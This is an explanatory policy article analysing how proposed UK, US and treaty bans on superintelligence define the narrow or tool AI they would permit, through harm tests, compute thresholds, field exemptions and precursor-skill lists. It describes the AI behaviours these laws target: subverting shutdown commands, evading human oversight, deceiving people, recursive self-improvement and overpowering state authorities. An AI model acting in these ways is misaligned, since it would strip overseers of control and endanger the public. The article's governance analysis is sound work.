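# How proposed bans on superintelligence define the narrow and tool AI they would permit

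## Why a ban on superintelligence must say which AI stays legal

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that would far exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks. Since 2024, campaign groups, researchers and a few legislators have proposed laws and treaties to stop anyone from building it. Most of these proponents want to keep other AI, such as the software hospitals use to read scans and the models chemists use to predict the shapes of proteins. Some of this is narrow AI, which can perform only one task or a small family of related tasks. Some campaigners use the term tool AI instead, for AI that stays under human direction. General-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks whatever its maker sells it for, is harder to classify, because the same model can draft a hospital letter and write the training code for another model.

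The best-known call for a ban did not define which AI would stay legal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed the statement. Its preamble said that AI tools might bring health and prosperity, but the statement was only a few sentences long, too short to define what counts as a tool.

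Legislators have since made the same promise. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed a ban in the UK Parliament, told the Commons that AI offered "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that superintelligence "would not be a tool", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the equivalent US bill, told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

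Turning that promise into law is difficult, as Sobel's case shows. In his speech he described superintelligence as something able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The definition in section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft behind his bill, instead depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the government, the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services. It includes none of the traits Sobel listed. The two descriptions may cover the same systems, but they don't have to. Computer worms, for example, have copied themselves and resisted removal for decades without threatening to displace a government.

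The verdict in a criminal trial would depend on whether the AI system was banned or permitted. Under the UK draft, an individual who develops superintelligence faces up to life imprisonment, and a company faces a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The American sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular system fell within the definition. Well before any trial, a drug company's lawyers would want to know whether the company's AI was legal.

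### The five texts

Most of the wording tried so far comes from two bills before national legislatures, one model treaty, and two policy proposals.

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, is a policy plan from ControlAI, a London-based campaign group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It calls on governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, and to support this with bans on some of the steps towards it. The plan has no legal force, though ControlAI has since drafted statutes.

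Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* (the Aguirre proposal) in March 2025. He wants governments to stop the development of AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage what he calls Tool AI instead. The essay includes concrete policy suggestions but no statutory text, and no legislature is considering it.

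The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, wrote its proposal as a treaty. Its Technical Governance Team published this model international agreement (the MIRI draft agreement) in November 2025, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The agreement would prohibit very large training runs and restrict research that makes AI more capable, while keeping existing safe applications available. It has no legal force unless states adopt it.

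The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the UK bill) brought the idea before a legislature. ControlAI wrote it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and intended it as a first step towards an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a brief case for a new law. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system. It would also monitor or restrict "precursors", which are resources, skills and research aims that the drafters regard as leading towards such a system. The core definition that Pinsent Masons quoted in September matches the one in ControlAI's earlier published draft, except that one plural noun is now singular.

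The bill is unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government left room for narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Even without government opposition, bills from individual MPs rarely become law because they compete for very little parliamentary time.

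The second reading, at which MPs first debate the principle of a bill, was due on Friday 13 November but probably did not happen. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, previewed a separate debate on 19 November and called it the first in the Commons chamber on the regulation of advanced AI, as did Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who secured it. They would be unlikely to call it the first if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. This is an inference, and the official record of the 13 November sitting would settle it. Missing the date would not in itself end the bill, since a sponsor can name another.

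Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the US bill, S.5493 in the Senate) on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system that shows one of six listed precursor traits, and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (published in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

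No committee appears to have acted on the bill since, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Del Schlangen reported in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that Casar thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September text, so its wording may well be used again even if the bill lapses.

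### Four ways to leave AI legal

From here on, "exemption" means any drafting that leaves a system outside a ban, though lawyers often keep the word for an express clause. Writing such a clause is the simplest method. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Parts 1 to 3 of the UK draft, which contain the definitions and the main offences, have no comparable clause for medicine, science or narrow AI. They do have a much smaller one for protected opinions. The draft treats an AI system's ability to manipulate people into harmful actions as a precursor skill, but those actions do not include any expression of opinion that the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

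A ban can also leave a system legal because its definition does not cover that system. Most of the AI that would stay legal under the UK draft would do so for this reason. Section 2 defines an AI system broadly, as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, and an ordinary spam filter would probably qualify. Section 3 then covers only systems that could overcome the authorities of the state. A spam filter could not, so it needs no exemption. But the draft also makes it an offence to automate AI research, and it requires developers of AI systems to take prescribed precautions against improving the precursor skills. Some of the work that would improve a system may therefore be a crime even if owning the system is legal.

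A third method is a numerical threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports, from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that the pause in the US bill applies to systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. This total is usually called training compute and measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models below the threshold are exempt from the pause, but the permanent ban still applies to any that show one of the six precursor traits.

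Finally, a law can ban a whole class of AI and let an official approve exceptions one at a time. Once the American pause ended, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, companies would submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing anything to the public.

These methods behave differently when the drafters fail to foresee something, which will often happen in this field. Suppose someone invents a useful kind of AI that nobody had in mind when the law was passed. Under a broad ban with a list of exemptions, it is illegal until the legislature amends the list. Under a ban with a narrow definition, it is legal from the first day, but so is an unforeseen dangerous system. A threshold treats useful and dangerous systems alike if their training took the same number of operations. Under a permit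 system, an official decides and can look at the particular case, but needs time, expert staff and a standard for deciding. Setting that standard brings back the original problem, because under a rule to approve "safe" AI, someone must still define "safe".

### Definitions that catch too much or too little

Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that its makers want to allow, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that they want to stop. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer illustrated both terms with a restaurant's "No dogs" sign, which is meant to spare diners from disturbance. The sign is over-inclusive because it shuts out a guide dog that would have slept under the table. It is also under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude a customer with a shrieking parrot.

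The owner could change the sign to "No disruptive animals". That fits the purpose almost exactly, but the waiter at the door must then guess how each animal will behave, and customers can't tell from the sign whether to bring the dog. Proposals to ban superintelligence face much the same choice. A limit of 10^25 operations resembles "No dogs" because anyone can apply it, though it corresponds only roughly to the danger. The UK draft's test of what a system could do to the state is closer to "No disruptive animals", since it fits the purpose better but is harder to apply.

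Neither fault can be judged without knowing what the drafters want, which is sometimes unclear. Schlangen's main objection to the US bill is, in effect, that it is over-inclusive. The first precursor trait the bill lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in the accompanying press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concluded that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

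This reading of the clause looks correct, but Sanders and Casar may intend that result. The bill's structure is some evidence against this, because it provides for a temporary pause on advanced AI and for charters afterwards, which suggests that they expect advanced systems to return under supervision. If the strongest of those systems already show a forbidden trait, the permanent ban covers them and their developers cannot apply for a charter. The sponsors did expect the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so perhaps a company could remove the trait and then apply. But it is far from obvious how anyone would remove the ability to do AI research from a model that is good at programming.

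Small changes in wording can greatly change how much AI a ban leaves legal. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, described superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By Stan's account, the bill they introduced three weeks later counts a system as superintelligence only if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equals a competent professional in twenty fields arguably meets the first definition but not the second.

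### Model, system or use

A definition must also specify what it applies to, and there are at least three possibilities. A model is the trained network, stored as a file of numbers called weights. A system is what someone runs. It often consists of a model and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. A use is what a person or an organisation does with the system.

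Suppose a hospital buys a program for drafting discharge letters, built on a large general-purpose model. If the law regulates uses, the hospital can keep the program, because drafting letters is plainly harmless. If it regulates systems, an inspector examines the program as installed and finds that it can only read patient notes and produce letters. If it regulates models, the inspector examines the underlying model instead. If that model exceeds the permitted size or ability, the ban covers the hospital's program and everything else built on the same model.

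That result makes regulating models look clumsy, but the alternatives have a serious weakness. A law that covers only uses leaves the weights in circulation, and anyone with a copy can put them to a different use the same day. A law that covers only finished systems has a similar gap, because a developer can move a model from a restrictive program to a scaffold with internet access and a budget. This may greatly change what the model can do in practice, even though the model itself is the same.

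Each bill covers more than one kind of object. The UK draft defines its offences in terms of systems, but on conviction the court must order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the weights, training data and hardware as well. The American bill's threshold counts the operations used to train a model, while its precursor traits describe a system. Schlangen noted that the prohibition extends to possessing, funding or internally deploying such a system, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the system off the market. The sponsors' September summary went further and included any system that "can easily be modified" to show superhuman abilities. Those words would cover a system that could easily gain such abilities through a change of scaffold. They would also make it uncertain again whether the hospital's letter-writing program is legal, if the model inside it is strong enough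 and a competent programmer could remove the program's restrictions in a week.

### What to ask of each criterion

Together, the five texts use six criteria: the harm a system could do, its field of use, its generality, its training compute, its autonomy, and whether it improves other AI. The same four questions apply to each.

A ban on developing superintelligence needs criteria that can be checked before the system exists, because its purpose is to stop anyone from completing one. Under Section 7 of the UK draft, a court could convict people who act with reckless disregard of the risk that they are developing superintelligence, even if no such system had ever run. Some criteria, such as a limit on total computation, can be checked in advance. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, will reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days, and both the developer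 and an inspector can calculate this before the chips are switched on. It is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do by then.

A ban's criterion is over-inclusive if it bans systems it should permit, and under-inclusive if it permits systems it should ban. We can find these errors only by testing the criterion on actual systems near the line, because almost any definition would permit a chess program and ban a hypothetical machine that overthrows governments. Systems near the line include a model that designs drug molecules and could design poisons, and a coding assistant that is sometimes used to improve AI software.

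When a law gives a benefit to AI systems that fit a description, developers will try to fit it while changing their systems as little as possible. A company might sell a general-purpose model as a "clinical assistant" to qualify for a medical exemption, or have an employee click "approve" every few minutes so that an autonomous agent counts as supervised. The UK draft partly addresses the second tactic by disregarding "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when determining whether a system exercises a precursor skill independently. An inspector would still have to judge how carefully the employee considered each approval.

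## Defining the ban by the harm a system could do, and permitting the rest

If a ban covers only AI that could do extreme harm, such as overpowering a government or destroying humanity, a program that reads chest X-rays stays legal without a medical exemption. A company would not avoid the ban by selling a dangerous system as a medical one, because the label does not change what the system could do.

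The UK draft relies on this method more heavily than the other texts, so the exact words of its definition matter a great deal.

### Section 3 of the UK draft, phrase by phrase

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to overcome certain public bodies.

The word "can" makes this a test of capability, so it requires neither actual harm nor any intent to harm by the developer. But the draft does not specify the conditions under which the system must be able to do the damage, such as the tools it has or the people helping it. Section 3 also doesn't require the system to act without human direction. A program that a hostile intelligence service could use to cripple police communications "can" therefore cause that damage, even if it would do nothing without an operator.

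Section 3 does not mention intelligence or generality either, so a narrow system could meet it. Several armed forces are developing radio jammers that use machine learning to disrupt unfamiliar signals. Such a jammer adapts its behaviour in the way section 2 requires, and one powerful enough to silence British forces would arguably be a superintelligence under section 3. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence would not be exempt. A court might avoid this result. In 2005 the judge Lord Hoffmann held that the ordinary meaning of a defined term can help to settle an ambiguous statutory definition, and nobody would ordinarily call a jammer superintelligent. It is still uncomfortable for a criminal statute to depend on such an interpretation.

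The draft defines neither "serious damage" nor "security". British statutes commonly leave national security undefined so that the term can cover new threats, and courts usually give ministers wide discretion to interpret it. In a prosecution under this draft, though, a jury would have to decide what "security" meant, and a conviction could carry a life sentence.

The damage must also happen because the system can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This causal link excludes some very dangerous AI. Suppose a narrow model could design a pathogen that would kill a million people. The damage to national security would be serious, but the disease would cause it, not a defeat of the police or the army. A prosecutor could reply that a bad enough epidemic would leave both ineffective, though that stretches the wording. If that argument failed, section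 3 would fail to cover such a dangerous model, and the draft would have to rely on its list of precursor skills to cover it.

The five verbs vary greatly in strength. Neutralising an army would be extraordinary, but smugglers circumvent the police every day, and so would an adaptive program that helped them choose routes. That program stays legal only because it would not seriously damage national security. A program that could break into an intelligence agency's network is a harder case, because stealing secrets even once might do serious damage. On a literal reading, a good but quite narrow hacking program could therefore count as a superintelligence.

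The "relevant human authorities" are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The list is closed, and it leaves out Parliament, the courts, the Bank of England and the devolved governments. These omissions may matter little, because a system able to subvert Parliament could presumably also subvert the government. The draft is less clear about whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. It joins them with "and", but it does so to define a term, so a court would probably treat any one of them as enough.

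These doubts do not affect most narrow AI. A model that predicts protein shapes does not affect the police or the army on any reading, so it needs no exemption, and the published draft contains none for it or for narrow AI in general. Under section 7, a developer whose system does fall within section 3 cannot argue in defence that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind" or was an adjunct to other research.

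### Comparable definitions in the other texts

MIRI's proposal sets a much higher threshold. The version of its treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability "that it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Neither a jammer nor a model that only designs molecules can plan, so neither meets this definition. It is far less likely than section 3 to ban a narrow system by accident, but it also does not cover an AI that could permanently seize power from every government while leaving people alive.

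The US bill covers that case. It defines superintelligence by a performance test and a harm test, and a system that meets either is illegal. The performance test compares the system with human ability across most domains or tasks. The harm test covers a system able to plan and carry out what Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, calls "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. "Undermining" could describe an effective propaganda tool, but reports of the definition in the introduced bill do not include that wording.

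A system is banned if it meets either of the two American tests, so the harm test can only add systems to the ban. Under the British definition, a developer can establish that a system is not superintelligence by showing that it could not overcome the authorities. An American developer who shows that a system could never disempower humanity must still show that it does not outperform people in most domains and has none of the six precursor traits.

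ControlAI has also worked with Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, which more than ten MPs from several parties support, would give a minister last-resort power to order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system counts as superintelligence under the amendment if it can compromise national security autonomously, evade human oversight and "upend international stability". Because "and" joins the three criteria, a system must meet all of them. The jammer and the hacking program probably wouldn't, because neither would evade human oversight on its own. The amendment is therefore less likely than section 3 to cover a narrow weapon.

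A loose definition also does less damage in an emergency power than in a criminal offence. A minister who orders a data centre to shut down will usually be reacting to something a system has already begun to do, whereas a prosecutor under Sobel's bill might have to show what an unfinished system would have been able to do.

### Applying the test before the harm

In September 2025 a lawyer sympathetic to a ban on advanced AI objected that if a law defines the forbidden system by the catastrophe it leads to, nobody can be sure the law applies until the catastrophe has happened. After human extinction, there would be no court to apply it. The lawyer argued that ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague boundaries because mistaking manslaughter for murder is terrible for the people involved but does not end a society.

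Vague boundaries also make a ban easier to avoid. Multinational companies arrange their taxes to comply with the letter of the law while defeating much of its purpose, and AI developers could hire lawyers to do the same. The objector preferred to copy arms control, which restricts things that inspectors can measure without having to predict a war. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb.

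The objection goes too far as a criticism of these four definitions. All of them cover a system that could do the harm, whether or not it has, and the law already regulates other objects this way. The Firearms Act 1968 applies to a "lethal barrelled weapon" even if nobody has ever fired it at anyone. Lawyers argued for decades about how powerful a gun had to be to count as lethal, until Parliament fixed the limit in 2017 at one joule of muzzle energy, which a laboratory can measure by firing the gun.

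No laboratory can safely test whether an AI system would defeat the British state, but testers can measure some of the abilities it would need. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told the Lords in January 2026 that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and that one of its priorities was to track capabilities that would help AI evade human control (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Such tests might show that a model can break into a simulated network, but someone must then judge whether it could also overcome the intelligence services, and expert witnesses would disagree. A poor result would also be inconclusive, because the same model might do much better with a different scaffold.

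So the objection holds as a point about evidence, and it is most serious during development, when there may be no finished system to test. The drafters seem to have recognised this, because each of the three full texts adds rules that apply before a system is finished. Under MIRI's treaty, breaching a limit is taken to show the developer's aim, while both bills list abilities that count as steps towards superintelligence.

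### MIRI's presumption about unauthorised development

Under the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It*, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it exceeds the limits in Article IV and the international agency that the treaty creates has not explicitly authorised it. Nobody then has to prove that the system could destroy humanity, or even that its developer hoped to build something powerful.

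Criminal law has used similar rules where intent is hard to prove. Singapore's drug law, for instance, presumes that anyone who possesses more than 2 grams of pure heroin means to traffic in it, unless they prove otherwise. Under the wording of MIRI's clause, by contrast, a developer who has exceeded the limits without permission cannot escape by showing that the project had a harmless aim.

A national weather service might want to train a forecasting model so large that it exceeds the treaty's limits. The model could not plan anything, including human extinction, so the definition of superintelligence does not cover it. But if the weather service trained it without authorisation, it would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The model's legality therefore depends on its size and the agency's permission, and hardly at all on the harm-based definition.

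The opposite error is also possible, because a developer who found a much more efficient training method might build a dangerous system without exceeding any limit. The presumption would not apply, and the authorities would again have to prove what the system could do. The treaty partly allows for this by restricting other "dangerous AI activities", meaning those that substantially increase the risk that someone creates superintelligence, and the agency can help to revise the list. For large projects, though, the presumption answers the lawyer's objection by replacing the harm test with a limit on scale, which an inspector can apply before anyone has finished a system.

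### Lists of precursor skills

Both bills keep the harm test but supplement it with abilities that might indicate a system is approaching superintelligence. Section 5 of the UK draft requires the Home Secretary to specify four of these abilities in regulations, and allows others to be added with Parliament's approval. An ability counts only if the system can use it "independently", which broadly means without meaningful human direction.

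- **Cybersecurity attack** is the ability to gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure.
- **Human manipulation** is the ability to persuade or deceive people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm, or that are materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security. It counts only if the nature of the action does not materially limit the ability, so a system that could talk people into just one kind of harmful act might not qualify.
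- **Financial resource acquisition** is the ability to obtain, control or direct enough money, credit or revenue to acquire infrastructure, services, staff or other resources.
- **High-risk technology development** is the ability to design, produce, modify or procure technologies that pose a substantial risk to public safety or national security. The draft names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and also weapons, vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm.

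The last of these would cover the pathogen-designing model that section 3 might miss, if it worked independently. But the definition also includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which every car is. An AI system that designed ordinary delivery vans would be permitted only if a court decided that vans posed no substantial risk to public safety.

The UK draft restricts attempts to improve one of these skills, but having the skill does not make a system illegal. Section 7 counts "activities designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill as activities that facilitate superintelligence, and anyone who intentionally carries them out commits the main offence. An improvement is material if an expert evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. Under this wording, a developer could face life imprisonment for making a program better at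 one listed skill, even if the program had no prospect of overcoming the state.

Under the American list, by contrast, a single trait is enough to make a system illegal. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call identified three more: the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

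The remaining one is probably the ability to resist being switched off. Sanders' office said the ban extended to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, and the summary by Sanders and Casar also lists this among the abilities the new agency should remove. This is an inference from the sponsors' descriptions, and the bill's wording may be narrower or broader.

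### A program that finds software flaws

Security teams use automated tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for AI systems that could find and repair such flaws without human help. The systems proved that a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it.

A program that only reads code and reports likely mistakes does not gain access to anything, so it lacks the UK draft's cybersecurity attack skill. Producing an input that makes a program crash comes closer but still does not amount to access. Suppose the developer improves the tool until it can write a working attack, and it uses that attack to break into a copy of the software on the company's own test machine. The tool then has the precursor skill, if it can work independently, even though the company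 consented to the break-in. The UK definition concerns what a system is capable of, and the same attack would work just as well on a stranger's computer.

Most tools of this kind would fall outside section 3, because breaking into commercial software does not overcome the government or the army. But the developer still risks committing the main offence by improving one. The draft has no exemption for authorised security testing.

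The draft's territorial rules make this odder, because they cover only activities in the UK. The draft also bans operating a superintelligence, but not operating a system that merely has a precursor skill. A Manchester bank could apparently buy an improved flaw-finder from a foreign company and use it legally, while a British company that made the same improvement would risk prosecution. The draft would not stop attackers abroad from improving their own tools.

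If the hacking trait covers the tool, the bank could not keep it under the US bill, which also prohibits possession. The bank's lawyers might argue that a program limited to finding flaws could never "lead to" superintelligence. That argument would succeed only if a court treated those words as a separate condition for each system, rather than as Congress's judgment that every trait on the list could lead to superintelligence.

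### A trading system that controls money

A bank might also use machine learning to trade shares with its own money. Suppose the system decides on trades within fixed limits, without an employee approving each one, and can spend the money only on shares.

The financial skill in the UK draft probably covers this system, which controls financial assets "sufficient to acquire" services or staff. The draft does not require the system to be able to buy these itself. It also sets no minimum sum, and a few hundred pounds is enough to rent computing power. If the bank trained a new version that could handle more money or earn better returns, an expert might well call that a material improvement.

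The bank could reasonably argue that better share trading fails the test in section 5, which requires that increased proficiency in a precursor skill be "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. But the draft orders the Home Secretary to specify financial resource acquisition as a precursor skill, and it defines that skill. A court would probably conclude that Parliament had already made the judgement for the skill as a whole, and that the bank could not reopen it for one system.

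Older trading software would be exempt because it follows fixed rules, not because it is safer. Such a program is not an AI system under section 2, so its developer could give it control of any amount of money without the program acquiring a precursor skill. In 2012, a faulty program of this kind at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

None of the five traits reported for the US bill concerns money, so controlling the bank's funds would not in itself make the system illegal under that bill, but other features might. A system that retrains itself every night on the day's prices arguably modifies its own functions. A system that learns by trial and error may also learn to profit by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts, which misleads other traders about demand. This practice, called spoofing, is already illegal in the United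 States. Under the bill, it might also make the system illegal to possess, because it would show that the system can deceive humans.

If the deception trait is as broad as Roll Call's paraphrase, it would cover much less worrying systems. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook announced in 2019, beat leading professionals partly by bluffing, but it could only play poker. The UK draft's manipulation skill would not cover Pluribus, because misjudging a bluff in poker is not the sort of serious harm the definition requires.

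Each of the UK skills would be useful to an AI system that was trying to overpower a state. A system that could hack, manipulate people, raise money and design weapons would be alarming, but a system with only one of these abilities may be an ordinary commercial product. Section 35 of ControlAI's draft addresses combinations by requiring ministers to report each year on the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities", but the draft's offences treat each skill separately, as does the American list.

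A ban could instead cover only systems with two or more of the skills. That would permit the flaw-finder and the trading system, but it would also let a developer build several specialised programs and then connect them through a scaffold. A rule on combinations would have to cover the assembled system as well as its parts, and someone could assemble the parts in an afternoon. This may be why both texts restrict each skill separately, even though doing so plainly covers too many narrow tools.

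### Whether current models already qualify

A second trait, besides the one about AI research, supports Schlangen's objection in Reason that the US bill would outlaw existing models. In announcing the bill, the sponsors also said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". So by the sponsors' own description, current models have at least two of the six forbidden traits, any one of which is enough to outlaw a model.

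Schlangen considered whether the word "greatly" in "greatly accelerate" might exempt them. The evaluation group METR had estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but the clause also covers a capacity to "automate" AI research, without that qualifier.

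Neither sponsor appears to have answered the article. Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the objection is to the permanent ban. His later idea of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would presumably drop the traits about hacking, deception and weapons, but it would keep the one about automating AI research, on which the objection mainly depends. The sponsors could reply that current models are already so dangerous that the ban should cover them, which would be consistent with much of what they have said about the industry. They would then have to stop describing the bill as a ban on something nobody has built yet.

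The UK draft would affect current models less abruptly. A model that can already hack into computers would stay legal to own and run unless it met section 3, but its developer could not set out to make it materially better at hacking. Developers of programming assistants would find it hard to avoid such improvements, because a model that understands software better will usually be better at breaking it. Section 13 addresses this by requiring regulations on abilities that are not precursor skills themselves but are likely to produce "transferable gains" in them, and programming is an obvious candidate.

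The same section gives developers some protection. The burden of complying with the regulations must be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why the regulations restrict no more activity than the threats require. These safeguards do not apply to the main offence in section 7, so a company could take every prescribed precaution and still be prosecuted for setting out to improve a listed skill.

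## Exempting AI by field or purpose

A law could list the fields in which AI stays legal, such as medicine, weather forecasting and driving, instead of the precursor skills it restricts. A legislator worried about hospitals and car makers might prefer this approach. Voters would understand the list, and companies could check whether it covers their business. But such a list protects the public only if a system built for one field can't do much outside it.

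The MIRI draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), provides "carve-outs" for "safe, application-specific AI activities", such as self-driving cars. The exemptions themselves are in Article IV, on training, and Article VIII, on research.

### What the MIRI draft permits

Article IV limits the size of training runs. It allows the agreement's technical body to authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety testing and anything else the body's Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a supervised run larger than the agreement otherwise allows, or create a presumption that the body will approve a smaller one. The weather service that wanted to train an oversized forecasting model could apply, but weather is not on the list, so the Director-General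 would have to judge the project safe. Even a medical company would have no right to an exception, because the body "may" grant one but does not have to, and the United States or China can veto it.

Researchers do not have to apply for the exemption in Article VIII. Research on a specific use is unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels". The next paragraph calls application-specific work "permitted and encouraged", with examples including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. That paragraph omits the words "toward ASI levels", so on its own it would not cover a project that made a small language model slightly better at reasoning. The omission probably matters little in practice, because Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine inspection.

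More seriously, Article II defines twenty terms but neither "application-specific" nor "general cognitive capabilities". Suppose hospital researchers find a way to make a language model reason reliably over thirty years of a patient's notes. Their research focuses on diagnosis, but the method would probably also work on legal files or a large codebase. As worded, Article VIII would then not exempt the research, because the method advances a general ability. Whether research is exempt therefore depends on the undefined condition, and the listed fields are only examples.

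Researchers could at least ask the technical body's Research Controls division for a ruling on the boundary. The division can also redraw the boundary, subject to veto. In an emergency, the Director-General can change it immediately for up to thirty days, which might restrict work that a laboratory had begun legally.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these exemptions as covering "narrow applications" and training for "narrow safety or medical purposes". Neither article uses the word "narrow", and the summary applies it to the uses of AI rather than to the models. The distinction matters because a fairly narrow application, such as answering patients' questions, may use a very general model.

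Article VIII of the treaty text accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's leaders, has no clause permitting application-specific research. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning". That restriction would apparently cover research on a modern equivalent of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics. At a minimum, the authorities would have to monitor such research. The exemption in the November 2025 draft prevents this kind of overly broad restriction, even though its key terms are undefined.

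### Purpose, training or ability

A ban can exempt an AI system based on the developer's declared purpose, the data or task used to train it, or what the system can do. A product can pass one of these tests and fail another.

A company can fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples, and then sell it as an assistant for doctors. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of such models built from its general Gemma 3 models, and reported that they kept the general capabilities of the originals.

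The assistant easily passes a test of declared purpose, because its maker says it is for medicine. Legislators can tighten such a test, as the EU has done. The AI Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't escape the rules for high-risk uses by excluding those uses in its terms of service while its advertising promotes them. The guidelines also treat high-risk uses as intended if the company's documents present the system as useful for almost everything.

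This would catch a company that sold a "clinical assistant" and advertised its programming skills, but not one whose documents all described a medical product, whatever else the product could do. The AI Act places the provider's duties on anyone who later gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. An equivalent rule in a ban would criminalise the customer who repurposed the medical assistant for programming, but by then the customer would already have the system. The AI Act also imposes separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can perform, so relabelling the assistant would not free the underlying model from regulation.

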